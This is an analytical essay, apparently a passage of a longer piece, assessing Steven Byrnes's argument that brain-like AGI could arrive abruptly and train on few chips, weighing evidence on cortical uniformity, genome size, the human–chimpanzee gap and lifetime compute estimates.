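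Byrnes's most direct argument for uniformity is anatomical. Some older parts of the cortex have three layers instead of six, and the tissue changes gradually from one form to the other. It is hard to turn one algorithm gradually into an unrelated one while keeping it useful at every step, whereas an engineer can shrink parts of a neural network little by little and keep it working throughout. Most of his confidence, though, comes from having spent years assuming that these hypotheses are true, using them to explain facts about psychology, and finding that the explanations keep working. That is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it gives other people less evidence, because a theorist's satisfaction with his own explanations is hard to check.

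Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur and brain theorist who co-founded the company Numenta, has also long defended a common cortical algorithm. He divides the brain into a "new brain", the neocortex, and an "old brain", everything else, whereas Byrnes counts several of the old structures as part of the learning system. They differ more seriously about goals. Hawkins compares the cortex's model of the world to a map, which can show someone how to get to a place but has no desire to go there, and he thinks engineers would have to add motives deliberately. Byrnes thinks that an AI could not carry out ambitious projects without wanting to, and that a working AGI would therefore need some version of the steering subsystem.

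Neuroscientists haven't settled any of this. Byrnes thinks modellers in the tradition of Randall O'Reilly probably agree with him, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree because they expect the cortex to contain inborn modules for particular tasks. He adds that most people in the field have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

### Differences between cortical areas

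Cortical areas differ greatly in their physical structure, and Marcus and colleagues collected many of the differences. Motor cortex lacks a clear fourth layer, which is a main entry point for signals in sensory areas. Its strongest local connections run downwards from layer 2 to layer 5, while sensory areas have prominent connections running upwards. About three quarters of the inhibitory cells in primary visual cortex belong to one class, while a different class is the most common in prefrontal cortex. The main excitatory cells receive signals on small outgrowths called spines, and those in prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines as those in primary visual areas. Some frontal synapses become briefly stronger with repeated use, whereas most excitatory synapses in the cortex become weaker. This may help frontal circuits stay active after a stimulus has gone, as they must when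 someone holds a phone number in mind.

Byrnes accepts such differences and treats them as different settings of one algorithm. Engineers can likewise give parts of a neural network different sizes, learning speeds and objectives while training all of it in the same way. He claims that a researcher who understood one area in detail would be well on the way to understanding every other. Some of the evidence supports his view. Areas of cortex that are closer together have more similar gene activity, which looks more like gradual tuning than a collection of separate inventions.

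Marcus and colleagues propose instead that the cortex contains distinct building blocks, which it reuses in different combinations. They offer a table of ten computations, with possible mechanisms and locations for each, and call it a preliminary guess. Visual areas might specialise in rapid classification and prefrontal areas in working memory, while other computations, such as directing the flow of information, occur in many places. One of the hardest is variable binding, or attaching a particular item to a role, as when a listener works out that "dog" is the subject of a sentence. They describe four quite different ways in which neurons might do this, and they don't know which is right.

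In an early reply, which he now warns contains mistakes, Byrnes went through the ten entries and argued that a single algorithm could cover nearly all of them. For instance, every area could learn sequences. People remember what a splash looks like as easily as a still picture, which suggests that even the visual areas store sequences. He attributed part of decision-making to structures outside the cortex.

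Byrnes's claim is about how the cortex learns, while the table lists what its circuits do. One learning rule can train a network to perform many different computations, so even a complete and correct table wouldn't refute uniformity. Marcus and colleagues challenge uniformity more directly by suggesting that genes specify some of the differences before any learning. Cells that look identical under a microscope could carry different molecular labels. In one area, a label might make a neuron connect to a particular partner, while in another area similar neurons adjust their connections according to experience. Tissue that looks much the same everywhere could therefore work in different ways.

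Recent brain maps haven't resolved this. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with hundreds of millions of synapses, but it covers only visual areas, so it can't be used to compare vision with planning. A wiring map also records connections at one moment, while the dispute is about the rules by which connections change. To test uniformity directly, researchers would have to measure those rules in sensory and frontal areas of the same animals. The primary sensory areas probably share much of a learning method. Frontal areas plausibly use it too, but the evidence for that is much thinner so far.

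### A missing ingredient outside the cortex

Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 critique, has since become sympathetic to Byrnes's picture. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he describes the cortex as a relatively simple and consistent learning machine. But he disagrees with Byrnes about what AI researchers still have to discover. He thinks they have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules, and have more to learn from the brain about training signals, which specify what a learner should try to predict or achieve, and when. Those signals come from the steering subsystem.

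Marblestone's evidence includes a 2023 atlas of cell types in the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. A disproportionate number of the types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone argues that evolution could build a general learner from a fairly generic scaffold, but would need many specialised parts to build a system to train it that suits one species. The atlas is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly, because those regions also control hormones, breathing and body temperature, and a count of cell types doesn't measure how complicated an algorithm is.

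The teaching can be elaborate in animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the learning centre. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it remembers from an older bird. The same circuits suppress the error signals when it sings to a potential mate. Byrnes suggests that the human brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. These circuits would allow simple inborn reactions to become attached to learned ideas such as friendship or embarrassment.

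An AGI would not need most of this, such as hunger or a squirrel's interest in acorns. It might well need something like curiosity or infants' attraction to speech. Nobody knows how many such signals general intelligence depends on, or how precisely engineers would have to tune them. If it needs only a handful, the cortex's algorithm would still be the main discovery. If it needs many, a team that had the algorithm would have a long search ahead, and might have to train a system for some time to test each new combination.

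Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, gives existing AI more credit than Marblestone does. A commenter on Byrnes's essay quotes him saying that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that biological neurons cannot run the standard training procedure for artificial networks in its usual form, so researchers might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain. Byrnes replies, in effect, that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would give engineers a program that could do everything the cortex does, including inventing new sciences, and that existing simulations of cortical theories are toys.

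That test shows that something is missing, but the missing part could equally be a learning algorithm or the right training signals. If Millidge is right, the cortex may well be uniform, but discovering its method would not cause a sudden jump, because AI developers would already be using much of it.

### What uniformity would establish

If the whole cortex runs one algorithm, developers would not need to invent separate methods for seeing, speaking and planning, and whoever understood one area would have a large advantage in understanding the rest. But this uniformity wouldn't explain why people build rockets and squirrels don't, since Marblestone notes that the learning parts of human and squirrel brains have largely the same structure.

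Uniformity also wouldn't show that the algorithm is simple, since a hundred million copies of an intricate circuit would be perfectly uniform. Byrnes has an argument for simplicity that he says doesn't depend on uniformity. He argues that a learner that can handle almost any subject has to rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He can see how an algorithm based on such principles might eventually arrive at quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the environment humans evolved in, but he can't see how a huge collection of special tricks would.

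This argument is persuasive against the idea that the cortex is a collection of tricks that each apply to one subject, but weaker against the idea that it runs an algorithm with many general parts. Directing information, holding items in memory and binding words to roles are useful in every subject, and a learner might need a dozen such mechanisms working together. Byrnes allows that the wiring and settings could be complicated, but says researchers could copy them from the neuroscience literature. He adds that some are probably unnecessary, since a few people live independently and hold down jobs without a cerebellum.

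Uniformity would not make the algorithm easy to find, either. After decades of work and billions of dollars, neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. Byrnes says that understanding the learning parts of the brain well enough to build AGI might take five years or a hundred. A slow search is compatible with his view, since a simple idea can take a long time to find.

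The complexity of the cortex's method could affect how abrupt the takeoff is. If the method has twenty components and a system with fifteen of them is already impressive, researchers will have to find the other five after the relevance threshold, and the world will have more warning. If no system is impressive until it has all twenty, the change could be as abrupt as Byrnes expects, however complicated the method is.

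## How large can the brain's design be?

The genome limits how complicated the brain's inherited design can be. A human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, and each is one of four types, which takes two bits to record. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, for the design of the whole body. Byrnes relies on this limit when he argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple even if the cortex is not uniform.

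The human genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) puts the number of neurons at about 10¹¹ and the number of connections at 10¹⁴. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A person can therefore inherit only rules for growing the wiring, although a worm with 302 neurons could inherit a complete list. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

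### Estimates below the ceiling

Much of the genome probably does nothing. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022), a blog post, starts from the common belief that at most 10–15% of it carries relevant information, which leaves 75–115 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 25 megabytes for the brain alone, which he equated with a million lines of code. He started from 800 megabytes for the genome, reckoned that removing redundancy would shrink this to 50, and assigned half of that to the brain. He called the compression lossless, but standard programs hardly compress human DNA below two bits per base, so his figure makes sense only if most of the discarded DNA has no function.

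Nobody knows what share of the genome specifies the brain, partly because many genes work in several organs. The share that concerns learning is even harder to estimate. Some of the brain's inherited design is useless to an AI, such as Byrnes's example of whatever determines which muscles contract when a person vomits. The specialised training signals that Marblestone describes in Asterisk would also take up space. The learning method could occupy a few megabytes or a few kilobytes.

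A design of a million lines of code would be compact enough to satisfy the premise as stated, since large software teams write programs of that length. It would provide much less support for the claim that little research remains after the first impressive result, because it can contain hundreds of separate ideas. To support a fast takeoff, the design has to be far smaller than the maximum the genome allows.

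### A short genome can be hard to understand

The biologist PZ Myers replied furiously to Kurzweil's estimate in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Myers denied that the genome contains the brain's design at all. In his account, it contains a set of molecular tools, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would account for about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's estimate. Nobody can tell from the sequence what RHEB does, so biologists had to discover by experiment how it interacts with other proteins and helps control cell growth. Myers concluded that simulating a brain from its genome requires first simulating an embryo's development.

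Kurzweil answered that he had meant we would understand the brain's "basic principles of operation" within two decades, not one. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that he had never objected to the date. The difference between simulating a brain and understanding its principles matters more than the date, because Byrnes's argument requires only an understanding of the principles.

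Myers objects in part that a living cell might contribute information that the genome lacks, just as a synthesiser supplies the instruments that let a small music file produce the sound of an orchestra. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) similarly credits the process by which an organism assembles itself with some of the information in the finished animal. Byrnes replies that genes also specify the machinery in the cell and the womb, so this machinery adds little design information of its own. The laws of physics and chemistry do contribute, but they are the same for a kidney as for a brain. The size of the genome therefore remains a rough upper limit on the length of the brain's design.

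Myers is right that the genome's size doesn't measure how much work it takes to understand the design. A few bytes of sequence can take biologists decades to explain. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to reach AGI by reading the genome, and he doesn't consider its size his best argument. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he grants that brains probably do some useful things in ways that people will never, for practical purposes, decipher. He got this intuition partly from a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in 1996, which depended on components with no apparent connection to its output.

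Byrnes thinks engineers can leave out the indecipherable parts. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) gives a general reason to agree. Evolution typically produces complex, mysterious and efficient things even where a simple, inefficient design would work almost as well, so the brain's complexity is very weak evidence that AGI will be difficult. But this doesn't show that a simple design for general intelligence exists.

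### Innate wiring or a learning method?

Even a very short design might not be a powerful learning method. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth. A colt, for example, walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador thinks children learn from so few examples mainly because they inherit wiring rules shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, whereas many AI researchers have supposed that the brain runs some undiscovered algorithm. These rules have to fit in the small genome, a constraint he calls the "genomic bottleneck".

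If Zador is right, engineers who copied only the cortex's learning rule would miss much of what makes it effective. Yet his view is closer to Byrnes's than it looks, because he expects the genomic bottleneck to favour general rules over narrow ones. He cites the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex as a sign that it has. He also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. The human genome could presumably have grown too, so he suspects that its small size is an advantage.

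Zador later helped to test how much skill a small genome can carry. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues used a small neural network as the "genome" of a much larger one. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

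A genome of 1,973 numbers encoded a network of 636,010 numbers for recognising handwritten digits. The rebuilt network read 94% of the digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. In a video game, a network compressed about 3,500-fold kept nearly all its skill. That is well short of the brain's 600,000-fold compression, but it shows that a short description can hold a good deal of specific skill. The shortness of the biological genome is therefore poor evidence that it mainly encodes a general learner.

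The compressed networks also did not become better learners. On colour photographs, they started ahead of networks that began with random connections, but then improved at the same rate. Some of the wiring did transfer. When the team reused only the first layer of the photograph network to read house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy with two thirds of the training a directly copied layer needed. But the digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that began with random connections.

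These experiments could not have discovered a new learning algorithm, because the team compressed the wiring and kept the learning rule fixed. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimising the two together. Until someone does that at a useful scale, the work leaves open whether the wiring or the learning rule matters more in what people inherit.

### The human–chimpanzee gap

Byrnes also argues from evolution in *Foom & Doom 1*. He points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people with the resulting brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. The two lines split at least five million years ago, or about 250,000 generations at twenty years each.

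Where the human and chimpanzee genomes line up, about 1.2% of the DNA letters differ, or some 37 million in total. To list these differences, we need to record each one's location and which of the three other letters belongs there. An efficient code needs about 7.8 bits for the location and 1.6 for the letter, so the full list takes roughly 350 million bits, or 44 megabytes. Most of these differences have no effect on the brain, and about half of them arose in the chimpanzee lineage.

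The 44-megabyte figure leaves out stretches of DNA that one species gained, lost or duplicated. Michael Nielsen uses a broader count of 125 million base pairs in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. At two bits each, they come to 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves about 16 megabytes. He compares that to 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles. He thinks a group could understand it all by dividing up the work, though perhaps no single person ever could.

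Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in this difference. Zador thinks they are much older. The basic organisation of the cortex was in place about 100 million years ago, and he knows of no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle that mouse brains lack. He thinks language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add once the rest works. That would support fast progress from mouse level to human level, but it would also mean that nearly all the difficulty is in reaching mouse level.

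Counts of brain cells fit Zador's view. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that rat brains may already contain every fundamental insight, and that evolution then had to supply blood to bigger brains and keep them free of cancer. An engineer could avoid those problems by changing one number in a program and buying more chips.

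Some genes are also found only in humans. One of them, ARHGAP11B, increases the number of cells that go on to produce cortical neurons. When researchers added it to marmoset fetuses in 2020, the cortex grew larger and more folded, which looks like scaling. Another, SRGAP2C, slows the maturing of connections between neurons in mice and makes them denser. This could be a change of settings or something closer to a change in how the cortex learns, and nobody has shown which. So far the evidence favours the view that the human brain is a larger version of an old design, with adjustments whose importance is unknown.

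### Culture as the rival explanation

People lived for a few hundred thousand years with roughly the present brain before they began farming. This suggests that much of the human lead comes from culture, the knowledge that each generation passes to the next. The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes this case in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation. If people could pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned, their children would still receive the equivalent of 120,000 adjustments in the time natural selection acts once.

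Culture can plausibly deliver enough information to account for a large difference in ability. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* puts 150 megabytes of text at the high end of what an American child overhears before the age of ten. At Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter, that is about 19 megabytes of information, slightly more than his allowance for the entire genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains. The comparison is crude, since a byte of overheard speech and a byte of brain design affect ability in different ways.

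On this reading, a modest change in the brain allowed knowledge to accumulate, and that accumulation produced the rest of the gap between human and chimpanzee abilities. The gap would then be weak evidence about how much a better algorithm would achieve by itself. AI also could not repeat the jump in the same way, because developers already train language models on much of what people have written down.

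Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or do algebra. Something in the human brain lets people absorb and create culture. Byrnes cites deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and invented one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do that. But it took a community of children to build the language, and later groups of pupils made it richer, so the case also illustrates how much people achieve by learning from each other.

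A brain-like AI could use existing culture from the start by reading. Adding to that culture might take many learners sharing discoveries over time, but Byrnes expects copies of an AI to share what they learn far faster than people can. Culture therefore weakens the inference from a small genetic change to a huge gain in ability, but it does not by itself make a fast takeoff unlikely.

### Short, but slow to find

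A "simple" design can mean one that is short to write down, one that people will discover quickly, or one that they will improve quickly once they have it. The genome is evidence only about the design's length.

Language models show that a design can be short to describe and still take many years to develop. In his exchange with Byrnes, Greenblatt says that a 30-page guide could convey much of their simple core, yet reaching today's systems took many years of research. Zador observed in 2019 that modern neural networks closely resembled those of three decades earlier, and he credited much of the progress since then to faster computers and larger data sets. Improvement was slow too, and in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes himself counted seven years from AlexNet to GPT-2.

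Byrnes accepts that a short idea can be hard to find. In 2025 he said that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might have an elegant proof even though generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. He also points to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence that the missing idea is complicated.

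Greenblatt also thinks the brain's design is probably far more complex than a language model's, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. He thinks that cutting it down to the complexity of a language model's core algorithm would greatly reduce its performance. Another commenter points out that the software in a modern AI data centre probably exceeds a gigabyte of source code, which is more than the whole genome. The two remarks are compatible, because most of that software has nothing to do with the learning method. The same may be true of the genome, so neither total is a good guide to the size of the learning method.

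Nielsen favours the search for a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists are more likely to try things. But he doesn't believe anyone will ever write an intelligent program in a thousand lines or fewer, and he expects the field to need many powerful ideas. He quotes the computer scientist Jack Schwartz, who said in a 1980s debate that some of the promised developments might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". A program short enough to print in a book can still depend on dozens of discoveries.

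### Twenty separate innovations

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* uses evolution to argue against Byrnes. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does little harm, so it builds complicated organs through a series of useful steps. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many innovations, each valuable without the later ones. The commenter imagines twenty, which would easily fit in the genome. Researchers might find a few of them and have an early form of AGI, perhaps one that is extremely expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled person. Finding the others could take years.

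Byrnes replies that a system with only some of the pieces would not look impressive. To impress people, it would have to do something that language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. Any missing essential piece might keep the system from doing that, so researchers would be nearly finished by the time anyone noticed. The commenter answers that this is possible, but that Byrnes gives no reason to expect most of the work to come before people notice and almost none after.

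The high bar set by language models partly explains why an incomplete system could go unnoticed for longer now than in 2010. This explanation is weaker for abilities that language models lack. An AI that could learn to handle the physical world as readily as a dog or a chimpanzee would be valuable in robotics, and those animals do so without whatever evolved last in humans. Byrnes accepts that early versions might make money in robotics, but expects most people to keep seeing the method as niche.

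Another commenter defends him with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder machines that also worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who borrow from the brain are in a similar position, because they needn't find its parts in the order they evolved. But they have reason to prefer an order that produces working machines along the way, since each success helps them decide what to try next and attracts funding. The commenter who proposed the twenty innovations also concedes that one of them might provide most of the benefit. If researchers find that one last, the change will be abrupt, even though evolution got there gradually.

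## How much computing and calendar time would training take?

A short design can still take a lot of computing to train. Greenblatt's thirty pages might convey the core of a language model, yet training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The argument's third premise is that a brain-like system would train quickly and with little computing on existing chips. The first evidence for this is that a human brain reaches adult ability in about thirty years on roughly 20 watts, so at least one way of learning needs no more computing than a brain performs in that time.

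### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor puts a number on that total by multiplying the brain's computing per second by the seconds between birth and adulthood:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, which rounds to 10⁹. The result is a twentieth of what GPT-4 used.

Nobody can directly measure how much computing it takes to match the brain, because neurons don't do arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. He gave most weight to adding up the computing needed to reproduce what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a signal crosses each one somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the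 effect of each signal, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Over a lifetime, the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second adds up to 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The anchor is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten thousand, not counting the uncertainty about whether engineers can match the brain's efficiency.

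Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to run a mind, and he pointed out that training an AI system usually takes far more. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took a billion times that to train. The lifetime anchor treats training as thirty years of ordinary running, which is fair for brains because they learn while they work. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes notes that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms differ. His claim that training would take little computing depends on the new design being like the brain in this respect.

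### Cotra's thousandfold allowance

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the same 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for human engineers doing worse than nature, which gives 10²⁷. She then gave less weight to totals so low that someone would probably have succeeded already. This raised her median to about 10²⁸, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. She gave this anchor 5% of the weight in her forecast and 65% to three estimates in which AGI resembles a 2020 neural network scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Those estimates centre on 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, depending on how long the system has to wait for feedback on its performance.

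Cotra's objection that companies could already have afforded such a run is based on prices in 2019, when 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used about 10²³ FLOP. She also objected that the figure didn't fit what researchers knew about neural networks. To learn with so little computing, a network would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computing power or less, and get useful feedback every few seconds.

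In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes answers both objections by pointing out that the algorithm is still unknown and unlike existing ones, so we can't infer what it would need from past budgets or the behavior of today's networks. This reply is sound, but it isn't evidence that the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. GPT-4's training used twenty times that figure without producing AGI, so 10²⁴ FLOP is evidently not enough with the methods of 2022, though it might be with a good enough method.

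Cotra based her thousandfold factor partly on comparisons between technology and nature, in which manufactured things took 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to make than their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times more to run. Byrnes objects that this counts the same disadvantage twice, since Carlsmith had already translated what neurons do into what chips do. At 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, chips would draw 200 kilowatts to deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is already ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts. Applying Cotra's factor as well would raise that to 200 megawatts.

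He is right about the energy, but the factor can also represent imperfect understanding. If engineers copy a learning method without all its refinements, their system may need many more steps to learn the same thing, and Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to chips doesn't account for those extra steps.

Byrnes expects the factor to be well below one, because running a method directly takes less computation than simulating the neurons that carry it out. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer if it did so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code containing a sine function.

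Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect emulator struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz PC, while emulators good enough to play on had worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The two PCs' clock speeds differ by a factor of 120, close to the factor of 100 that Byrnes takes off for the brain, for which he says he offers no justification. But the programmers could tell which details to drop by checking whether the game still played, whereas engineers would have to know which details of a brain are irrelevant before they could leave them out.

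His guess is also for a mature program. He expects a factor below one after people have spent a few years making the algorithm efficient, and he excludes "the very earliest thrown-together implementations". If the first working version were a thousand times less efficient than the mature one, how long training stayed expensive would depend on how fast the algorithm improved. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports that better methods have cut the computing needed for leading AI models about threefold a year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 30% a year. At the threefold rate, removing a thousandfold inefficiency would take a little over six years, but nobody knows whether a brain-like design would improve that fast.

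### One gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch. He puts the total training computation at 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's. He expects researchers to use more hardware in practice, perhaps ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips introduced in 2022), and training to take "maybe a couple weeks".

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the times are easy to check:

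| Estimate | Training total (FLOP) | Time on ten H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's 2025 guess | 2 × 10²² | 23 days | 3 |
| A lifetime at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 10²³ | 116 days | 12 |
| A lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ | 3.2 years | 116 |
| The same with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 3,200 years | 116,000 |

These times assume that every chip works at full speed, which rarely happens. At 40% of full speed, the 23 days become 58.

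Training on ten chips would take "a couple weeks" only at the low total. At Carlsmith's central figure, it would take longer than the whole two-year takeoff. A team with 116 chips could still finish in 100 days, and many companies and universities can obtain that many. Even with Cotra's factor, the run would fit in today's largest data centres. Training could therefore be short across a wide range of estimates if many chips can share the work, but a handful of chips would be enough only near the bottom of that range.

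Byrnes considers training on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second at ordinary precision. At that rate, reaching 2 × 10²² FLOP would take more than seven years. Byrnes's figure of "many months" would require either an even lower total or less precise arithmetic, which graphics chips can do several times faster.

His 2023 post explains where the low numbers come from. He argues that 10¹⁴ synapses is a better count than 10¹⁵, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and generous rounding. He prefers a signal every ten seconds to one every second, and one FLOP per signal to a hundred, because a neuron's branches may do little more than combine inputs with simple logic. This puts the brain at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second before he applies the discount for running the method directly, so he calls 10¹⁴ a very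 conservative upper limit. Each step is defensible, but every one lowers the estimate, and if two or three are wrong, the ten-chip run would need hundreds or thousands of chips.

Byrnes put a 75% probability on one RTX 4090 being enough to run an AGI as capable as John von Neumann at human speed. Most forecasters are much less confident. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to run an AGI that matches humans, measured five years after someone first demonstrates one. Byrnes suspects that their definition of AGI is much less demanding, and that a huge, inefficient language model might meet it. His estimate applies three years after people widely know how to build such an AGI, so it is little guide to how much computing power the first one would need.

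He lists the ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss an important principle that saves the brain a lot of computing, and build AGI by brute force instead. That possibility deserves substantial weight, since engineers usually get a thing to work before they understand why it works.

In his comment on the 2025 essay, Greenblatt similarly predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes had replied to this kind of objection in 2023, arguing that far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group might find the method and push it to human level on the machines it already has. Either could happen, but once outsiders can see that the method is promising,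 a company with 100,000 idle chips has an obvious reason to try it at full scale without waiting for an efficient version.

### Memory and moving data

Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and fast enough data transfer, and he notes that these, rather than arithmetic, are often the constraint. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the strength of every connection, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step.

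Byrnes thinks an AGI could manage with far less. He first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes (10¹¹ bits) of learned information. At least a tenth of the cortex probably stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and he reckons this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold at most about ten times that. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach about the same total.

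That works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which sounds absurdly low. Byrnes argues that the figure is so low because synapses also do the computing, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. A chip can store the fact once and fetch it whenever needed. Similarly, each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately to detect edges, whereas an artificial network can apply one edge detector across the whole image.

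Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. He also conceded that he had confused the knowledge a system ends up with and the memory it needs while learning. A learner may have to keep track of many hypotheses that turn out to be false, and can shrink only after discarding them. This matters more for training an AGI than for running one, so the gaming card is less plausible as training hardware.

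An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, too little for the revised figure, while ten H100s have 800 gigabytes. But Byrnes also says that he may be deeply confused about this and that an AGI may need 10 to 100 terabytes, roughly what it takes to store every synapse. Jacob Cannell expects training to need around 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory required. Ten terabytes would fill about 125 H100s. Those chips could also perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so a large memory requirement would rule out training in a basement without making training slow.

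Chips also have to fetch data from memory before they can use it. Cannell points out that a leading chip of 2022 could perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes, so it reaches full speed only if it uses each number about a thousand times per fetch. Byrnes answers that 10¹² bytes per second is plenty, because the chip could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second and people don't search their entire memory for every thought. With 100 gigabytes, the rate drops to ten times a second, which may be enough to think at human speed, but not at the hundredfold speed Byrnes wants for training. Ten H100s could split the data and read all of it about 300 times a second, which is roughly a hundred times human speed if a thought takes a third of a second.

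### Can thirty years of experience fit into weeks?

Adding chips shortens a training run only if the chips can work in parallel. AlphaStar's training used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, so Byrnes reasoned in 2021 that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP might take 140 days, with the system processing about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. A brain-like method might be harder to split across chips.

AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages per second between its parts. The fastest supercomputer on the same measure reached 10¹⁴ in 2021. If a brain-like system had to send all those messages between chips, it would barely run at human speed, and training could take decades.

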